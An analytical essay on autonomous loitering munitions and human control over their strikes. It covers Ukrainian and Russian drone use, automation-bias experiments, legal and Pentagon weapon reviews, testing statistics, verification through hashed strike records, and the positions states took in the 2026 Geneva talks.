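The public record of the war in Nagorno-Karabakh later in 2020 has a similar gap, although that war produced far more video. Azerbaijan owned an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all designed in Israel. Bode and Watts report that public records of destroyed Armenian tanks, radars and trucks don't identify which type of munition made each strike. Video of a dive can show what the weapon hit, but it rarely shows whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

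### Why jamming pushes towards automation

In Ukraine, both armies use radio jamming to cut the link between pilots and their drones. According to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, jamming has caused thousands of drones to crash early. If the pilot has marked a target before losing the video feed, software can keep guiding the drone towards it.

In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot known as Mex described such an attack, at a distance of 20 kilometres, on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," the pilot said. The pilot had lost some control over the last part of the flight, but without the guidance the drone would probably have crashed short of the tank, in a place the pilot had not chosen.

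How often software flies the last part of an attack is known only roughly. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and says the change has largely solved the jamming problem. But a soldier called Bohdan, whose unit had tested the software, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Both accounts could be right, since units have different equipment and the software has improved. Given both, it would be unwise to assume that software now flies the last part of most drone strikes.

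Independent analysts mostly describe software that helps with particular tasks. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with that person. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, another American think tank, found that such systems typically did not locate, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the existing capability "task-level autonomy" and lists tracking, navigation help and guidance at the end of the flight.

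In these accounts, the person still decides what to attack. The government in Kyiv has also said repeatedly that any decision to strike must remain in human hands, but no outsider has checked this policy against a sample of strikes. It also does little to show how well the person can see the target. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, no operator any more"), a report by Мартищенко for Radio Liberty, quotes an enthusiastic account of the software, according to which the operator may not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a small square.

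That remark matters more for human control than most official statements do. A pilot who recognises a tank before software starts following it has already judged the target. If the software instead finds something the pilot can't make out, the pilot may still press the button, but is approving only a square on the screen. Official definitions would treat the two strikes alike, as long as the weapon waited for approval. Under almost any account of meaningful control, the pilot in the second case would have to wait until the picture was clear enough to check, which uses up time and brings the drone closer to the jamming.

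Connecting a drone to its pilot by optical fibre protects it from jamming without automating it. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had taken this simpler course, which he considered far more effective than AI-based targeting. Jamming doesn't block the signal in a fibre, so the pilot can keep watching and steering until impact. An army that says jamming forces it to automate is therefore overstating the case, at least for short flights.

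Ukraine automates more when the target is another drone. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in a June 2026 news report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026) that one company had automated 95 per cent of the process of intercepting a Shahed. The system takes over only after an operator has selected a target and authorised the engagement. The figure comes from a minister promoting a government-backed programme, and it counts steps in a process, so the remaining 5 per cent can include the whole decision to attack. It also cannot be applied to strikes on the ground, because a Shahed in flight has no crew and no bystanders beside it, though wreckage can fall on people below.

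### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 seems to have used AI for much more than help with the final approach. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage.

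The analysts had several reasons to think the drone chose its own target. According to Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026), the drones had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals back to base. Investigators also found small computers suited to running AI. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) adds that developers had trained the system to recognise gas tanks.

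The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could approve the strike or call it off. It doesn't alone show that software selected the target, because a Shahed flying to a fixed point needs no operator either. The conclusion that software did so depends on the recognition software and on how Ukrainian specialists interpreted it, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The evidence is still much better than in Libya, because there is a date, a place, three named victims and a wreck that other people could examine.

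If the account is right, this was a category and area mission, and the category was a very poor choice. Unlike a radar, which is military by nature, a gas tank is usually civilian, and one in a city is likely to have people near it. A sensible limit on target types would have ruled out the mission no matter how well the software worked.

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. So the software apparently didn't select the three people who died, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall. But nobody could notice the customers on the forecourt and turn the drone away. Headlines such as those of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) present the drone's autonomy as established, but the articles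 draw on the same newspaper investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Steered by hand in Kherson

Some of the worst documented drone attacks on civilians involved pilots who had nearly complete control. In May 2025, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported on short-range drone attacks on the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro in Kherson province. It found that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians there since July 2024 and injured hundreds more, striking ambulances and people who were walking, cycling or driving. The commission had interviewed residents and studied hundreds of videos, many from Russian military-linked Telegram channels.

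It concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, as well as the war crime of attacking civilians. By October 2025, it had traced similar attacks along more than 300 kilometres across three provinces. Russia denies targeting civilians.

The live video was central to the finding because these pilots could watch a person on a bicycle, follow that person and then attack, whereas a shell that lands on a bus stop may have been meant for something else. One such drone strike might be a mistake, made because the picture was blurred or in the last seconds when it was too late to correct, but it is very hard to explain hundreds of them over many months as mistakes.

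These pilots steered their weapons until impact, and they had information, time and the ability to turn away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say the attacks were under human control and served bad ends, which seems right. Control gives a person the chance to obey the law and makes it easier to identify who broke it, but a pilot who wants to kill civilians will use the same control to do so.

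The attacks on cyclists in Kherson are a weak argument for automation. Commanders who tolerate them could just as well send out software that attacks anything on a road, which would leave less evidence of intent. The attacks do count against the hope, central to the moral argument from mercy, that a human pilot will tend to spare people. Whether pilots do so depends a great deal on what their commanders order, reward or punish.

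### What experiments find about automation bias

Most operators are presumably trying to hit lawful targets, and for them the danger is automation bias. Bode and Watts discuss this risk but did not test anyone for it. Psychologists have run such tests, mostly on civilians.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures labelled as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its label and had to decide whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answers. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in about 58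 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

A rough calculation shows what a tendency like that could do to a human check. Suppose software proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets and 50 of them are civilian. An operator judging alone would recognise 40 of those 50, but gives in to the software on 60 per cent of them:

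40 × 0.6 = 24 correct judgements abandoned

40 − 24 = 16 civilian vehicles spared

So 34 civilian vehicles are hit, compared with 50 if there were no operator and 10 if the operator stood firm. The check is still worth having, but it prevents only 16 of the 40 mistakes that the operator was able to see.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. Participants had to rely on a fading memory of the picture, which gave them some reason to listen to a second opinion. An operator with live video can look again if there is time.

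*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to find out who is most vulnerable to automation bias. Respondents had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could revise their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them more trusting of AI. Respondents also reacted to how competent the adviser sounded and how thoroughly it had supposedly been tested, so briefing operators from a manufacturer's brochure could lead them to trust a system too much.

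Knowledge doesn't fully remove the bias. In a 2025 trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with the help of a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to question its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against about 85 per cent for the others.

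The effect of time pressure can depend on when an automated aid gives its advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some of them with an automated aid. When the advice came before the search, people did worse with less time whether or not they had the aid. When it came afterwards, only people working without the aid did worse with less time. Even so, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

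That last result is a problem for any defence of human approval based only on accuracy, because a hurried person may mainly add mistakes when the software is very good at the task. But luggage screeners have one narrow question to answer, and the correct answer is known. An operator also has to judge whether a correctly recognised army truck is worth the danger to the people beside it, and none of these aids was designed to make that judgement. The study does suggest letting operators form their own view before they see the software's output, whereas a screen that opens with a box already drawn around the truck shows them that output first.

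### From volunteers to drone crews

None of these experiments tested drone crews in combat, and the participants faced no danger and killed nobody. A drone pilot in Ukraine may have flown hundreds of missions, and may also be exhausted, frightened or angry. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to soldiers there, for example by claiming that they defer to software 60 per cent of the time.

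The general tendency probably carries over, since trained soldiers have made this kind of mistake in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Bode and Watts, who studied air-defence systems before loitering munitions, cite these shootings as a case in which combat pressure made it harder for crews to question a machine. A few accidents can't show how often such mistakes happen, and each had several causes, but they make it difficult to argue that military training alone solves the problem.

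Soldiers can also trust the software too little. Someone who has watched it lose track of a truck on rough ground, as Bohdan's unit apparently did, will check it carefully or switch it off. That caution may not last as the software improves. An operator who has seen it get 200 targets right in a row has little reason to spend ten seconds checking the next one, and operators get less practice at catching mistakes as they become rarer.

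## Testing and verifying human control

An army can test its operators together with their weapons before a war to find out whether the operators still catch rare mistakes. It can also examine its own software and give orders to its own units. A foreign government usually has to rely on wreckage, video and the other side's word. Tests that satisfy a state about its own munitions may therefore do little to reassure its neighbours.

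### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. They consider how the army expects to use it, so a favourable review doesn't make every later strike lawful. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its Department of Defense directive on autonomy requires a legal review when the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

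A reviewer can judge a rifle bullet largely by examining and firing it, but judging a loitering munition also requires considering the software, the mission and the operator. A munition that proposes trucks as targets and waits for approval might be acceptable if each operator handles one munition at a time and has 20 seconds to look at each target. An operator handling ten might approve targets without checking them properly. A useful review would state such conditions instead of simply passing the weapon.

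Reviewers also need to know why a weapon's answers are correct. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which aims to make Article 36 reviews more systematic, gives the example of a soldier who sees a man receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières and concludes that he is a civilian. The man is a civilian, but the organisation also treats wounded fighters, so the soldier was right by luck. A test that counted only correct answers would still score his conclusion as a success. The same paper describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own recognition software, a human operator and outside intelligence. If communications fail, only the software remains, which may not be enough to justify an attack. A review therefore has to cover the weapon's use both with and without communications.

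Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in its performance. They quote an American statement that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". The United States concluded that good design and testing can do more for human judgment than requiring an operator to press a button. If so, the case for human control depends partly on the quality of the tests. Article 36 doesn't oblige a state to publish its review, and the government that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful.

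### Senior approval in the United States

The American directive adds a policy review to the legal one. Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the three must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

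- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by stopping sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack

The last three exemptions cover only weapons used against objects. An ordinary Switchblade falls under the first exemption, but a munition with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval.

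As Just Security points out, doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons semi-autonomous. The directive partly guards against abuse of this classification. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use or modify it outside the exemptions without the senior review.

Besides accuracy, the officials who approve a weapon for service must verify that operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off, that realistic tests included enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves badly. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment and know the limits of the weapon's autonomy. These requirements are sound because testing the software alone would miss many failures of control.

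In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, though the testing rules still apply. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision in which Congress has required notice of such waivers within 30 days. As of March 2019, the Pentagon had not required a senior review of any weapon. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the process has ever stopped or changed one.

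The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for rewriting the directive. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, though officials may have issued a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also orders a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for rigorous testing and "controllability", the ability to monitor and correct a system. A new directive could follow either set of instructions more closely.

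### When an update reopens the review

Unlike a bullet, a loitering munition can change overnight after it has passed a review. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar lesson of the war in Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than armies can.

Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Adding trucks to the target list of a radar-hunting munition would clearly require a new review. Moving the munition from a desert to farmland might also require one, even if its code stays the same. A guided weapon that previously did not need senior review normally needs it once an autonomous mode is added.

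Retrained recognition software is a harder case. Suppose the old version mistakes 2 per cent of each kind of civilian vehicle for army trucks. The new version mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles overall, but 20 per cent of school buses, so it is more accurate on average but far more dangerous outside a school. Neither the old test results nor a new test without school buses would reveal this.

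An army can't repeat every trial for every software update. If a munition received new software each week and each version needed 300 trials, testers would have to run 15,600 a year. The directive allows simulation and other automated tools where feasible, but a simulator covers only the situations its designers thought to include, such as a passing bus or a soldier surrendering. The directive also calls for algorithms that engineers can reprogram rapidly to correct bad behaviour. That is sensible, but rapid reprogramming also makes it easier to field a version that nobody has tested properly.

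It matters who decides whether a change is substantial. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise, but only when one of the services or agencies asks. It would be safer to settle some cases in advance. Any update that affects what the munition recognises, when it waits for approval, what it does without a link or how quickly it obeys an abort command could automatically reopen the review, while a correction to the map display would not. The White House memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

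### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run 300 trials of a munition and it never strikes a wrong target. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a weapon that makes rare mistakes may get through 300 trials without making one. If the munition made a mistake once in every 100 uses, the chance of 300 clean trials would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

Any higher error rate would make such a clean record less likely still. Statisticians therefore give about 1 per cent as the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. (A quick way to find it is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.) If the army then uses 2,000 of these munitions, the bound allows for:

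2,000 × 0.01 = 20 wrong strikes

The munition's true rate of wrong strikes may be much lower than this upper bound, but the trials haven't shown it. Testers would need about 6,000 trials without a wrong strike to lower the bound to one in 2,000 uses. Destroying a munition in every trial would cost about $1 billion, at the $170,000 the US Army budgets for each Switchblade 600. Testers can save most of that by breaking off the attack before impact or by carrying the camera on a reusable aircraft, but then they learn less about the final dive.

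The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield and are independent of one another. Three hundred flights against the same ten trucks, on one range in good weather, provide much less evidence than 300 independent flights in varied conditions. An enemy will also hide vehicles and set out decoys. The directive therefore calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Its standard is "sufficient confidence" in the results, but it gives no figure, so officials set the thresholds.

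### Why most suggestions can be civilian

As with the two roads compared earlier, the traffic matters as much as the software. Suppose recognition software finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it will flag on average:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military vehicles

500 × 0.02 = 10 civilian vehicles

More than half of the vehicles the software suggests are civilian. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise it as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 499.5 of the 510 vehicles correctly. Nearly all of those are civilian vehicles that it did not suggest.

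If an operator has to approve each strike, the result depends on how well that person checks. An operator who refuses 80 per cent of the civilian vehicles the software suggests, and mistakenly refuses 10 per cent of the military ones, leaves 2 civilian and about 8.6 military vehicles on the list. This reduces the civilian share from 51 to 19 per cent, which is a large improvement but probably still far too high for an army that wants to obey the law. Operators have to be tested too, because their refusal rates cannot be measured by testing the software alone.

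### Testing the operator

Testers can assess human control by giving operators a series of simulated missions in which most of the software's suggestions are sound but some are wrong, such as suggestions to strike an ambulance, a burnt-out truck or a vehicle whose crew has surrendered. They must record both the share of bad suggestions each operator refuses and the share of good ones the operator accepts, since otherwise a person who refused everything would get a perfect score. They can also run the same missions without the software to see whether it improves or worsens operators' decisions.

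Small trials also leave wide margins of error. An operator who rejects 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 per cent. Planting more errors would narrow the interval but make the trial less realistic. Operators who see an error in every fifth suggestion soon learn to look for them, whereas in the field there might be one in 200. At that rate, a trial with 20 errors needs 4,000 suggestions, or about 22 hours of work at 20 seconds each. An army could spread this over months by hiding occasional errors in routine training.

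Control also depends on time, which testers can measure directly. They can have a cyclist appear at an unpredictable moment in the dive, then record how long the operator takes to send the abort command and how much time is left before impact when the munition begins to turn. A test should report slow reactions as well as the average, because the average alone would not show that one operator in ten needs 5 seconds to react instead of 2. It should also give each operator as many munitions as the army intends to in war, and include a commander who is impatient for a strike, because an operator who has time to refuse may still not dare to.

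*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. An auditor could check compliance from a time-stamped record. The rule would prevent the fastest automatic approvals, but an operator could still spend the 5 seconds looking at a blurred picture or looking away. It would work better as a minimum alongside tests with planted errors than as evidence that the operator exercised judgment.

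### The Responsibility Quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a single number for the human share in a decision. In the simplest case, software labels each object as a target or not, and the operator, who sees the label, decides whether to strike. The formula is:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

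Here Y is the software's label and Z is the outcome, strike or no strike. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an outcome with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is:

H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person knows the label. The operator scores 0 if the label determines the outcome and 1 if knowing the label doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

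Suppose the software labels 50 vehicles as targets and 50 as non-targets, and three operators each strike 50 of the 100. H(Z) is then 1 bit for each operator.

| Operator | Strikes on labelled targets | Strikes on labelled non-targets | H(Z \| Y) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the label | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 bits | 0% |
| Reverses one label in ten | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.47 bits | 47% |
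| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 bit | 100% |

For the second operator, the calculation is:

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

The coin-tosser's perfect score shows the measure's main weakness, which is that it records how much the operator changes the outcome but not whether the changes are good. A careful operator can also score very low. If the software labels 500 vehicles as targets and 500 as non-targets, and the operator disagrees only once, to spare a school bus, the score is about 1 per cent, even though that refusal may be the whole reason for having an operator.

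Douer and Meyer also calculated the human share for an ideally rational operator, using a measure of how well the operator and the software each distinguish targets from other objects. When the software scores more than twice as high as the operator, the human share falls below 20 per cent. At more than three times as high, it is close to zero. If the two score equally, the share is about 40 to 60 per cent when both are skilled and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to rely on weak software.

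The human share can rise again if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious a mistake is. With software three times as good, a large enough disagreement raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who cares much more about hitting civilians than the designers did would therefore be right to rely less on the software, even if it is better than the operator at identifying targets.

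Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The model supports the narrower claim that requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that the person has much influence. Because it leaves out time, the model gives the same score to an operator who must approve a strike and one who can only stop it, although these roles are very different for a munition that may lose its link. It also assumes that operators know how reliable the software is and that conditions stay the same. The model is most useful as a warning sign in operator trials. If a score is near zero, testers should check how the operator responded to the planted errors. The low score is harmless if the operator refused them, but if the operator approved them, the human check is failing.

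### What a foreign inspector can't see

Another state can carry out these tests only if the owner allows it. Even with access, an inspector would have trouble telling a human-guided munition from an autonomous one, because the only difference may be software that makes one of them wait for approval. The owner could also change that software after the inspection.

A physical inspection can sometimes show that nobody could have called off a strike, as the missing antenna did in Zaporizhzhia. But finding an antenna doesn't establish human control, since a munition with a working radio may still choose its own targets. Finding recognition software doesn't prove that the munition chose its target, either. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones also carried software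 that could identify and prioritise targets and keep the drones flying after they lost the signal. Someone examining a wreck could find that software without learning whether it or an operator had chosen the target.

Inspectors could ask to read the source code, but few armies would show an opponent how their weapons recognise targets, because the opponent could use that knowledge to deceive the weapons. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the weapons in the field ran the code they had read. This would be harder than counting missile silos and bombers, which are large, few and slow to build. Ukraine alone makes millions of FPV drones a year, and any of them might receive different software after leaving the factory.

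### Sealed records of each strike

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep secured records showing that a person controlled each engagement, rather than try to prove what a weapon can do. If another state raised a credible suspicion about a strike, investigators could ask for its record. This approach suits weapons that differ mainly in software, because it examines what happened on a particular mission.

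For a loitering munition, a useful record would contain the video the operator saw, the software's suggestions, the operator's commands and the time of each. The state could keep the record secret and give an international body only its *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the video from the hash. When investigators later receive the record, they recalculate the hash and compare it with the one the international body holds. If anyone has altered even a single frame, the two will not match.

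Storage would not be a serious obstacle, even for Ukraine's army, which logs 60,000 mission results a day. With a common type of 32-byte hash, a day's deposits would total about 2 megabytes. If each mission produced 15 minutes of compressed video at 1 megabit per second, the army would have to store just under 7 terabytes a day, which fits on a few hard disks.

Investigators wouldn't need to watch it all. If 5 per cent of strikes had no real operator and investigators picked 60 records at random, the chance that they would miss every such strike is:

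0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 5%

That result depends on the records being complete and genuine, which a hash cannot guarantee. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the deposit. A state could stage an approval after the strike and deposit the hash of the false recording, unless it had to make the deposit within seconds. It could also omit autonomous strikes from the records. Investigators would then need independent evidence of a strike, such as a wreck, a crater or a witness's video, to notice that a record was missing. They might find such evidence after an explosion at a city petrol station, but rarely after one in an empty field.

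The record can also stop when it matters most. The strike destroys the munition, so the operator's equipment has to keep the record, but that equipment stops receiving video when the link fails. If the munition then continues, nobody can tell from the record whether it followed the marked truck or switched to another. A recorder that could survive the explosion would add weight and cost to a small aircraft.

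A genuine record shows that someone pressed a button and, with the video and the times, what that person looked at and for how long. It can't show whether the person was thinking, but it still gives outsiders far more information than they have about most strikes today. However, a government at war would be reluctant to release videos that reveal its tactics or expose its soldiers to prosecution, and an investigation that begins months later can't stop the next attack. The proposal is therefore more likely to restrain a state that expects to answer for its conduct than one that doesn't care.

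Armies can also use such records themselves, to find operators who approve everything and software that keeps proposing buses as targets. According to Arms Control Today, a US Senate panel's 2026 draft would require records of the data and logic that autonomous weapons use to select targets. A state that already kept these records for its own purposes could much more easily deposit hashes of them.

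### Building confidence without proof

States can also take smaller steps, called *confidence-building measures*, that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. A government could publish how it reviews weapons, declare which of its munitions have an autonomous mode, or explain what its munitions do when the link fails. It could invite foreign officers to watch an operator trial and let them choose when the simulated cyclist appears. The visit would give them information about the abort command and the training of the operators they met.

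A demonstration would tell observers much less about other units than about the one they saw, and a government would naturally show its best crews and its most cautious software. Declarations have a similar weakness, since a state could hide an autonomous mode by leaving it off the list. But they do commit the state to a specific statement. If a government has declared that a munition always breaks off its attack without a link to its operator, and several wrecks and videos show the same model continuing, other states can point to a specific contradiction rather than just voice suspicion.

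## What governments require and what they have agreed

Almost every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether existing law requires enough control, how much of it a person can exercise before launch, and whether states should adopt a new binding rule.

### Governments that rely on existing law

In September 2026 Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, but that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects the weapons to reduce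 the harm that war does. Under Russia's position, a government that built a munition without an antenna could call its choice of search area a method of control, and other states would have no agreed minimum standard by which to challenge that claim.

The United States also starts from existing law, but wants governments to spell out what that law requires. Its own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". At the same meeting, the American delegate praised the expert group's paragraphs on control and human judgment and said the group had run out of time on other matters, such as when a state should review a modified weapon. The United States suggested a multi-year mandate with more sessions, subgroups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Supporters of a treaty may see this as a way to delay one, but the long argument over "group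 of targets" showed that there is real technical work to do.

In the expert group's last week, Israel objected to "human judgment and control" as a single concept, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel was concerned that some readers might take the phrase to mean ongoing control over the weapon, including supervision during flight. It said people could exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. A person controls the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, in much this way.

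Britain reached a similar position with a different argument. It said that a person makes the legal judgement and that "measures of control" then carry it out. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human, but Britain argued that people supply only some of these measures. On the British view, a commander who sets a munition to break off when it loses its link has controlled it, even though nobody acts when the link fails. That seems right when the setting stops an attack, but is less convincing when it lets one go ahead.

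Turkey put its reading on record shortly before the group adopted its report, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. Turkey was ready to join the consensus on these understandings:

- References to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL.
- They do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.
- The word "must" restates each state's existing duties, which for Turkey do not include those of Additional Protocol I.
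- A weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.
- The text is no step towards a treaty, and it obliges nobody to share source code or training data.

Turkey's view of constant control has some support from the Red Cross, which told the same group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The dispute was over a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore called this impossible, citing air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. That example is valid for air defence, but it applies poorly to a munition that circles for 15 minutes, because its operator can usually act until the last few seconds if the link holds.

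China has committed itself to less than any of these states. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the convention, but did not say whether those rules should be legally binding. It also said that states should settle the next mandate by consensus.

Ukraine's stated policy is that people make any decision to strike, even though jamming pushes it to automate. Because this is a national policy, Ukraine could change it without anyone else's agreement.

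### Governments that want a treaty

Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument by the end of the September session, and that 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 states make up about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 supporting states, 66 of them parties.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches", which could undermine existing law. Panama argued in the expert group that someone has to be legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law, and that human control makes it possible to determine who. Bangladesh, worried about weak drafting, warned that allowing people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" could reduce their role to a remote formality, and that phrases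 such as "can limit" made safeguards optional.

These states don't all want the same treaty. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and politically binding provisions. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the convention, where the large military powers take part and each has a veto. Panama saw little value in keeping the expert group without a mandate to negotiate. It proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it merely repeated itself.

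### What the September 2026 text requires

The expert group's report, dated 4 September, is not binding. According to the chair's summary, it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, explains how people exercise them, and lists measures to support them. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, and Canada had said during the debate that they could do so before or during an attack. An officer who limits a munition's search to one valley and 20 minutes, and then has no contact with it, could therefore claim to have exercised indirect control.

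The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The September text has "control and human judgment". "Human" now describes only judgment, where before it described both nouns, so a timer or a boundary in the software can more easily count as control. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one. Greece did so because the paragraph makes clear that humans exercise the control.

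Under the December draft, states "should" also take certain practical measures. The table shows what happened to those measures in the later text, along with some wording that was added and then removed between the two texts.

| Element | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Still in the draft in the final week, without figures |
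| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Missing from the draft in the final week |
| Timely deactivation, or a means of self-destruction or self-deactivation | Included | Still in the draft in the final week |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone by July |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon itself | Included | In dispute to the end; France later listed it among the absent points |
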